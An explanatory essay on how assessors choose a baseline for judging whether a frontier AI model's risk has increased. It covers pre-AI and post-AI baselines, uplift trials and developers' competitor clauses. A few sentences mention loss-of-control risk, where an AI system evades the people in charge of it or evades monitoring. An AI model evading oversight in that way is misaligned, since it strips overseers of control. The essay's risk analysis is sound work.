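# Choosing the baseline for judging whether an AI system's risk has increased

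## What it means to say that a risk has increased

In AI risk assessment, a baseline is whatever an assessor compares a system with to judge whether its risk has risen or fallen. AI developers make such comparisons when deciding whether to release a new model, and outside evaluators and regulators make them when checking those decisions. Much of the concern is about misuse, such as a model helping someone with little training acquire a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Some is about loss of control, where an AI system evades the people who should be in charge of it.

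An assessor can judge an AI system's risk against a world without modern AI, the models that anyone can already use, people who do the same work, or the developer's previous model. The assessor can also drop the comparison and ask whether the risk exceeds a fixed limit. These approaches often give different answers, even on the same evidence. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed developers' policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

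### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, a definition that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take from international safety standards. Absolute risk is the total, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is a difference, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define it:

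marginal risk = R(system) − R(baseline)

The change in risk is R(system) − R(baseline), where R(system) is the risk with the system available and R(baseline) is the risk under the comparison the assessor has chosen. If the difference is above zero, the risk has increased, but only relative to that baseline.

Assessors like the difference because it is easier to measure than the total. Williams and colleagues think the absolute risk of any one model is hard to quantify, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. Suppose N people a year attempt some harmful task, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does damage s. The expected harm is N × p × s. If a new model changes only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, the marginal risk is N × s × (p₁ − p₀). An assessor can tell whether this is positive without knowing N or s, and needs them only to calculate its size.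 But the assumption that only the chance of success changes may be wrong, because a model that is easy to use may also raise N by tempting people who would never have tried before.

p₁ − p₀ is one way to express *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the baseline tools. Measuring uplift therefore requires a choice of baseline, though readers of test results can easily miss this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that studies of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks typically compare a model's outputs with internet search results, and some leave the comparison implicit.

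To measure an increase in risk, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a scenario without large language models, sets each parameter using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk these models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small firm. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and its marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This figure covers AI as a whole, so a developer cannot use it to tell how much risk one more model would add.

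The formula fits loss of control badly. The general methodology notes that such scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. R(baseline) is then zero, and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. If the baseline is last year's models instead, R(baseline) is no longer zero, and the marginal risk is lower than the absolute risk.

An assessor may describe risk as a range of harms, each with its own likelihood, rather than as a single number. A model that helps defenders repair software and also helps one skilled gang of attackers could make small breaches rarer and a very large breach more likely. Whether risk has increased then depends on how the assessor weighs fewer small breaches against a higher chance of a very large one.

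### Where a model's risk comes from

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as stating falsehoods with confidence. An affordance is something a model's tools and setting allow it to do. If a developer connects an unchanged model to a web browser and a payment account, the model gains affordances, which may increase its risk.

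Developers base their safety frameworks mostly on capabilities, so a reported rise in risk is often, strictly speaking, a rise in a test score. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which risk levels trigger which safeguards, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that many of these frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting of use. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because they regard capabilities as a proxy for risk that is easier to evaluate than risk itself.

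### What a claim of increase has to state

The claim that a model increases a risk is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is compared with, under what conditions it is tested, how the risk is measured, and how large a difference counts as an increase.

The comparator is the baseline, and it needs a date as well as a name because "existing tools" refers to different tools now than it did in 2023.

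The size of an increase in risk depends on how the risk is measured. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If the risk was 1% beforehand, it rises to 1.01% if the increase is in percentage points, but only to 1.0001%, a rise a hundred times smaller, if the increase is a proportion of the existing risk. Their template for a risk limit avoids this ambiguity by using percentage points. The quantity measured could still be the chance of success per attempt, the expected number of successes per year or the expected financial loss, and these can change by very different amounts.

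Test conditions include how the testers prompted each model, which tools they gave it, how much effort they put into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, and which safeguards were in place. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, before mitigations, from residual risk, after them. An assessor who compares a new model's residual risk with an old model's inherent risk is mostly measuring the effect of the safeguards. Comparisons across companies are especially unreliable because, as Williams and colleagues warn, a rival's public statements may be based on test methods that differ from the company's own.

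The margin is how large a difference must be to matter. In drug trials, the non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that researchers agree in advance to tolerate. Several AI developers have written frameworks that let them relax safeguards when a rival has not matched them, on the grounds that this would not *meaningfully* add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies would first have to establish what counts as "meaningful". A developer that has not set a number in advance can choose the margin after seeing the result.

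### The reference class problem

A speaker who states all of this still faces a problem much older than AI. To put a probability on a single case, one has to treat it as a member of some group, called the reference class, and use the frequency in that group. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that any one thing belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

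That advice is of limited help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the problem for a case that belongs to two classes with different frequencies, where neither class contains the other. Neither class is narrower, so Reichenbach's rule may well not determine which to use. Narrowing the class indefinitely doesn't work either, because a life insurer who wants to know whether Alice will die within a year would find no past customers identical to her in every respect.

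Courts have faced the same problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's Kennedy airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court needed to know how much he had smuggled in total, over what may have been eight trips. A government statistician estimated the amount using data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between September 1990 and December 1991. The statistician could instead have used smugglers caught anywhere, or smugglers who lived in New Jersey, or even toll-booth operators, since Shonubi was one, though that last group would have given a very different result. Shonubi belonged to all of these groups, and nothing about him showed which was the right one to use.

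Better statistics would not remove the disagreement, because equally accurate models can assign very different risks to the same person. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a comparison of two models that predict death in intensive care. Across 11,320 patients, the two were about equally accurate and their average predictions differed by one percentage point, but for 19.8% of the patients their predictions differed by more than 20 points. In a smaller example from Stern, three of six patients will die, and the six are split into a high-risk group of three with two deaths and a low-risk group of three with one. There are nine ways to make this split, all equally accurate, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

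Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides the problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what *the* probability of an event is. He thinks this question dissolves once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. For example, there is no single probability that a model's user causes harm. There is one probability given that the user is a novice and another given that the user has a chemistry degree, and the two can differ without contradiction. The epistemological question is which of these probabilities should guide our decisions, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

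Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in bulk. When two models disagree about many people, those people form a reference class, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. A hospital with thousands of discharges can use this method, but assessors of catastrophic AI risk mostly can't, because they have few models to judge and very few outcomes of the worst kind to learn from. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem persists for a single case.

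The reference class and the baseline are separate choices. The baseline determines which risk to subtract from R(system), while the reference class determines the values of both R(system) and R(baseline). Two assessors can agree to compare a new model with internet search and still report different marginal risks because one tested biology students and the other tested office workers.

### Two families of baseline, and a fixed limit

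Most baselines compare a system either with a population or with its own past.

A population norm compares the system with a group of others. The group may be specialists who do the same work, or novices with the tools and knowledge they had before modern AI models (the pre-AI baseline). It may also be AI models in use. The post-AI baseline is the present world, including the riskiest models already available. Some of these comparisons have a long history outside AI. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI that replaces an existing process. It compares the AI with that process because the true outcomes needed to measure each one's absolute risk are often unavailable.

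The other family compares a system with a predecessor, either an earlier version of the same system or the developer's previous model. The EU's Code of Practice uses a related comparator, the safe reference model, whose risk counts as acceptable. Doctors make both kinds of comparison. A blood pressure that has risen from 100 to 118 is still within the normal range for adults, but a doctor may want to know why it rose. Similarly, an unusually cautious AI system can become less cautious and remain safer than its rivals, and a system that improves with every version can still be the least safe on the market.

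A fixed limit belongs to neither family, because it involves no comparator. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit is a test of whether a risk is acceptable, not whether it has increased. But an authority can also cap the *increase* in a risk instead of its level, and then it needs a baseline.

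### One model, five verdicts

The following numbers are invented. Testers measure how often novices complete a dangerous task with various kinds of help, and the authorities tolerate a success rate of up to 6%. With the new model, novices succeed 9% of the time.

| Compared with | Figure | New model's 9% against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with pre-AI tools | 5% | 4 points higher | Risk has risen |
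| Novice with the developer's previous model | 7% | 2 points higher | Risk has risen, by less |
| Novice with the best rival model | 8% | 1 point higher | Risk has barely risen |
| Trained specialists | 30% | 21 points lower | Novice still far below specialist level |
| Tolerated limit | 6% | 3 points over | Unacceptable |

If the assessor has agreed to a margin that tolerates a worsening of up to 2 points, the new model passes against its predecessor and the rival but fails against pre-AI tools. It also fails against the limit, as do the predecessor and the rival. Withholding the new model would not bring the novice's chance down to 6% while the rival remains available.

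The comparison with specialists looks the most reassuring, and it depends most on the measure. Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 specialists make the attempt each year. The specialists succeed 6 times, and the novices succeed 50 times with pre-AI tools or 90 times with the new model. A novice with the model is still much less likely than a specialist to succeed on any one attempt, but the model adds 40 successes a year, more than six times the specialists' total.

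The rival's 8% may also be low partly because of weak elicitation. If a more determined tester would have got 10% from it, the new model is the safer of the two and its marginal risk is negative, not positive.

All of these figures apply to a particular group of novices. Suppose that group was biology students, and that people with no laboratory training have a 1% chance of success with pre-AI tools and a 3% chance with the new model. For the untrained group, the new model is well within the limit, and the increase over pre-AI tools is 2 percentage points instead of 4. But the proportional increase is larger, because their chance of success has tripled while the students' has not quite doubled.

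## Comparing with a world without modern AI

An assessor who uses the pre-AI baseline asks how much more harm people could do with a new model than with the search engines, textbooks and software they had before modern AI. The main argument for this baseline is that it stays fixed as models improve. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time with pre-AI tools, and the best available model raises this to 7% one year, 9% the next and 11% the year after. Each model raises the success rate by only 2 points over the one before, but the increase over the pre-AI baseline grows from 2 points to 4 and then 6, so the assessor can see that risk is growing.

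*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines the pre-AI baseline through an example, a world with only 2023 technology. The paper recommends that developers state whether they use this baseline or a post-AI one, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline also keeps a developer's result from depending on its rivals' releases. Under a post-AI baseline, a company's marginal risk falls whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous, even if its own model hasn't changed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns that using them as the baseline could let total AI risk grow exponentially. If every developer used the same date, readers could more easily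 compare reports across companies and years. Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of a shared baseline as one of the field's open problems.

The pre-AI baseline can also help an assessor calculate absolute risk from marginal risk, since R(system) is R(baseline) plus the marginal risk. In some fields, an assessor can estimate R(baseline) from decades of crime statistics and incident reports that predate modern AI. No comparable record exists for a baseline that includes last month's models.

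The idea of marginal risk spread in AI policy partly through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of these models. The assessor identifies a threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper concluded that research at the time could not establish how much open models added to the risk of misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, compared with existing technology. The second step removes only open models, so the baseline can include closed ones and is not strictly pre-AI.

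### The baselines in company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger is that nobody could already cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework again uses 2021 as an example date for those tools.

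In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising this framework. The 2021 wording also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The wording defines the second of that document's three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. For the lowest tier, OpenAI compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date. A model could therefore fit the lowest tier because it offers little advantage over a 2026 search engine, and also fit the second because it offers a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021.

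For AI that improves AI, the *Preparedness Framework* uses a later date. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would, relative to their "2024 baseline". Those researchers already had language models in 2024, so this baseline is fixed but not pre-AI. There is also no agreed date for "pre-AI". OpenAI's earlier-dated threshold uses 2021 and the academic definition uses 2023, while ChatGPT came out between the two, in November 2022.

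Amazon's framework of February 2025 tested whether a model provides material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. The phrase has no date, and they point out that existing tools might include other models. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the same ambiguity. The forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

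A threshold can name a baseline year without anyone testing against the tools available that year. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 and rated it High. The model scored 85.0% on a test of biological-risk knowledge, against an indicative threshold of 80%, with refusals counted as correct answers to allow for ability that safety training may hide. Such a test has no control group, so the 80% threshold stands in for the comparison with 2021, and someone had to judge what score would amount to meaningful help for a novice.

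### How an uplift trial builds its control group

An uplift trial makes the comparison directly. Researchers recruit people from the group of interest and randomly assign them to two arms. The control arm gets pre-AI tools, including the internet, and the other arm gets the same tools plus AI. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in skill and background. Because both arms have the internet, a difference in their success comes from AI rather than from internet access.

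Most published trials have tested planning on paper or finding information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to learn five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in, of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. None of the novices had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols or teacher, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

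The 76 people in the control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an outsider for help. The 77 people in the AI group had the same internet access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, this group got them too.

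All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned, so that both arms would start out equally familiar with the models. The investigators and statisticians did not know who was in which arm, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both arms before anyone scored them. Participants knew their own arm because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot.

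### What the laboratory trial found

The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed it, as did five people without AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
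| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row does not show that AI made people perform worse. Two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the order, and the 95% confidence interval for that arm's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times it. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference on any individual task was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI arm's higher success rate in cell culture was statistically significant.

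Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI arm had completed the step, so AI seems to have helped people get further even though it did not help more of them finish.

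The trial was too small for the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core sequence. At the control group's actual success rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. A modest effect may still matter if completing one dangerous project is enough to cause a disaster.

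OpenAI does not define "meaningful" help numerically, so its threshold does not settle whether a factor of 1.4 qualifies. But the company writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, an interval that reaches 2.62 gives little reassurance.

The participants also differed from the novices in OpenAI's definition, who have a basic relevant technical background. Half studied biological sciences or a related field, about a third studied other technical subjects, and the rest studied humanities or something else. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole project. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also used older models, none later than Claude Opus 4.1, whereas OpenAI's main model in October 2026 was GPT-6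 Astra.

The trial is good evidence that a model's test scores can be a poor guide to what a novice does with it in the lab. Models of that generation outscored experts on biology tests, yet participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Hong and colleagues think that more practised users might get more out of the same models, so part of the gap between test scores and lab results may come from how people used the models.

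### Estimating a world without AI

Nobody can run a trial of real ransomware attacks, so assessors have to estimate the pre-AI risk of the harm itself. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, the assessor picks a scenario and splits the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying these gives the expected annual harm.

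The assessor first fills in all four quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, and at least one specialist reviews the scenario. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, SaferAI's researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three errors.

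The assessor considers AI only after this. They take a set of hacking tasks that developers use to test models and rank them by difficulty. Experts then answer questions such as "if this were the hardest task a model could reliably solve, how likely would this gang be to write working malware with it?" They answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution for the total harm.

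In an invented example without AI, 20 gangs each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, so the baseline is $8 million a year. With AI, 24 gangs each make 8 attempts a year, 6% succeed, and each success costs $2.5 million, for a total of $28.8 million. Because the increases multiply, the expected harm is 3.6 times as large even though no single quantity has gone up by more than 60%.

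An error in the baseline can badly distort this result. If the true pre-AI success rate was 2%, the baseline is $4 million and AI has multiplied the harm by 7.2, twice the first figure. The total with AI is still $28.8 million if the experts judged it independently of the baseline, but they may not have, because SaferAI gives them the historical figures as background.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios and finds that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the others. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but the models often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of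 attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

The laboratory trial gives some idea of how far off expert estimates can be. Before it, Hong and colleagues asked specialists and practised forecasters to predict the results. They predicted that 12.0% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 27.0% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. In a group of 76, chance could easily explain the first miss but not the second. In this trial, at least, the forecasters were better at estimating what people could do without AI than what AI would add.

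### Objections to the pre-AI baseline

"Pre-AI" could mean the world as it was in 2021 or today's world with the AI taken out. Suppose cheaper equipment and better videos have raised novices' success rate from 5% to 6% since 2021, and AI raises it to 9%. Their success rate has then risen by 4 percentage points, but AI is responsible for only 3. A trial can measure those 3 points by giving its control group today's internet without AI, as Hong and colleagues did. OpenAI's wording suggests measuring all 4, because it fixes the tools at 2021. Both questions are legitimate, but an assessor has to pick one. Today's world without AI is the better baseline for measuring what AI has added, and using it doesn't require recreating the conditions of 2021, which nobody can do.

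But removing AI from the baseline is getting harder. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so a control group with ordinary internet search has AI help, and the trial measures only what a chatbot adds to that. Researchers can block the summaries, but participants can still read web pages written with chatbots. Researchers could give the control group an archived copy of the older web, though this would make the setting less realistic. Otherwise, trials described as comparisons with internet search will gradually become comparisons with AI.

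The people in the control group change as well. Someone who has done years of coursework with a chatbot may be less capable without one than a novice was in 2021. A comparison with such people would overstate how much AI helps relative to 2021. It could also understate the help, if people retain what they have learned from AI. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that previous experience with language models changed AI's effect on cell culture, but they could check only that one task, and this does not directly measure lost skill. Someone who wants to know what would happen if AI vanished tomorrow should not correct for lost skill, because it would affect the outcome.

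People in the control group can also cheat by using AI. If a share *c* of them use it as much as the other arm does, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the true one. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had used it constantly, the difference would have shrunk by only about 5%, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Cheating that nobody admits to is more worrying. If a third of a control group did it, a true difference of 3 points would be measured as 2. Researchers can limit cheating by supplying the devices and monitoring them during sessions, but in a trial that lasts for weeks they can't watch what people do at home.

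The pre-AI baseline is weakest for loss of control, where R(baseline) is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The Morris worm of 1988, a possible precedent from ordinary software, spread across the early internet much faster than the student who wrote it had intended. But its history probably does not provide a useful rate for AI systems that might plan or deceive people, because a worm does neither. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its tiers for this risk by how a model's work compares with that of expert humans and how well the model can evade monitoring, rather than by comparison with the tools of 2021.

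## Comparing with the AI models already available

The case for the post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models people can already use, is that it measures the effect of a developer's decision. Suppose a rival has released a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, with safeguards that are easy to get around, and a company is about to release an equally capable one. Strict safeguards would cost the company money and frustrate biologists with legitimate questions. They would also prevent little harm, because anyone the company refused could go to the rival. A comparison with the tools of 2021 would make the company's model look dangerous, even though the rival's model would still be available if the company withheld its own.

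Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Williams and colleagues grant that scaling back safeguards seems reasonable when a similar model lacks equivalent protection. They also suspect that companies worry about losing ground to less careful competitors, though no framework lists this as a reason. But strict safeguards can also bring in business by earning customers' trust and preparing a company for later regulation.

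Biosecurity offers a partial precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but these laboratories are strictly regulated. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Even under GAMAB, the European transport principle, the comparison is with the state of the art, whereas a developer using the post-AI baseline can compare its model with the most dangerous one on the market.

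### The clauses in company frameworks

By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. Amazon's undated reference to "existing tools" was the vaguest. The other five used the comparison for different purposes.

| Company and version | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | How strong OpenAI's safeguards must be |
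| Anthropic, July 2026 | Competitors' capabilities and safeguards | Whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well to protect the model from theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | How capable Microsoft rates the model |

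In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework, first published in 2023, that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

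OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

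Anthropic has changed its position more. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Because the clause covered models that did not exist yet, two developers could in principle each have cited the other's next model as grounds for lowering safeguards.

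In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI, where Williams and colleagues work, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

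The comparison with rivals now matters mainly when Anthropic decides whether to continue. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

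Under the new policy, the comparison can also make Anthropic more careful. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it. For models able to automate AI research, Anthropic also commits to delay if necessary when it is clearly in the lead, or when every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither commitment applies when careless competitors are close behind, which is when the pressure to keep going is likely to be greatest. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing then.

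For the most serious biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's newer model therefore can't keep an Anthropic model below the threshold, although it can affect what Anthropic does once the threshold is crossed. Meta instead sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because either one could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

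Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in 2025. In February it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept the option of securing a model less strictly if it is no more capable than public models with weaker security. This use of the comparison is the easiest of the five to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice lets a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to guard against theft, but find it less clear whether the Code allows this for other safeguards.

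### Checking that a rival is more dangerous

Williams and colleagues divide the claim behind these clauses into three steps. The company must show that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They add that the frameworks do not explain how companies would take these steps.

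The first is hard because companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a rival's model. If it relies on the rival's announcements, it may believe an exaggerated claim and relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

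The danger at the second step is that a company underestimates its rival's safeguards. Competitors keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders can't always detect a safeguard by watching how a model behaves. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

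A company is more likely to make a mistake when it compares itself with several rivals. Suppose there are five, none riskier than the company, and it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be riskier. If the errors are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one rival will seem to justify weaker safeguards. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to look for such a rival and little incentive to check whether it is actually riskier.

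Companies could reduce these errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Open-weight models are even easier to test, because anyone can download one, measure what it can do and try to remove its safeguards. The post-AI baseline is therefore more reliable when the comparison is with open-weight models. OpenAI made this comparison before releasing its own open-weight models in 2025.

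### Whether misuse would stay the same

According to Williams and colleagues, even if the rival's model is as capable and less well protected, total misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

In an invented example, 1,000 novices a year attempt a dangerous task, and 5% succeed with pre-AI tools. A company and its rival have equally capable models, either of which would raise the success rate to 9% if it had no safeguards. The rival's model has no safeguards, and the company's safeguards block all dangerous help.

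| Situation | Successes if the company keeps its safeguards | Successes if it drops them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows about the rival's model and can use it | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Only 300 people know about it | 62 | 90 | 28 |
| Everyone can use it, and both models together raise success to 11% | 90 | 110 | 20 |

The companies' argument assumes the case in the first row. In the second row, 300 people use the rival's model and the other 700 use pre-AI tools. When the company drops its safeguards, its model gives those 700 the same help as the rival's. The result would be the same if all 1,000 people knew about the rival's model but 700 found it too hard to run.

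Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable. Developers do not always publicise dangerous capabilities, so people may not know that a model can help them with a particular crime and may use a better-known but less capable one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a chatbot on a website to an open model can require computing power and technical skill. Many of the novices whom safeguards are meant to stop may therefore be unable to use an open model, even if it is available to everyone.

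They consider the third condition unlikely to hold, because models can have complementary strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. Two models with the same overall score on a dangerous-capability test could be more useful together than either is alone, so a company can't prove that its model adds nothing just by showing that the scores match.

### Accidents and loss of control

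The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the victims are not looking for a dangerous model. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot was probably using whichever chatbot they already had. Williams and colleagues also give examples of chatbots assisting suicide attempts or contributing to "AI psychosis", meaning harm to a user's mental health. These harms grow with the number of people exposed.

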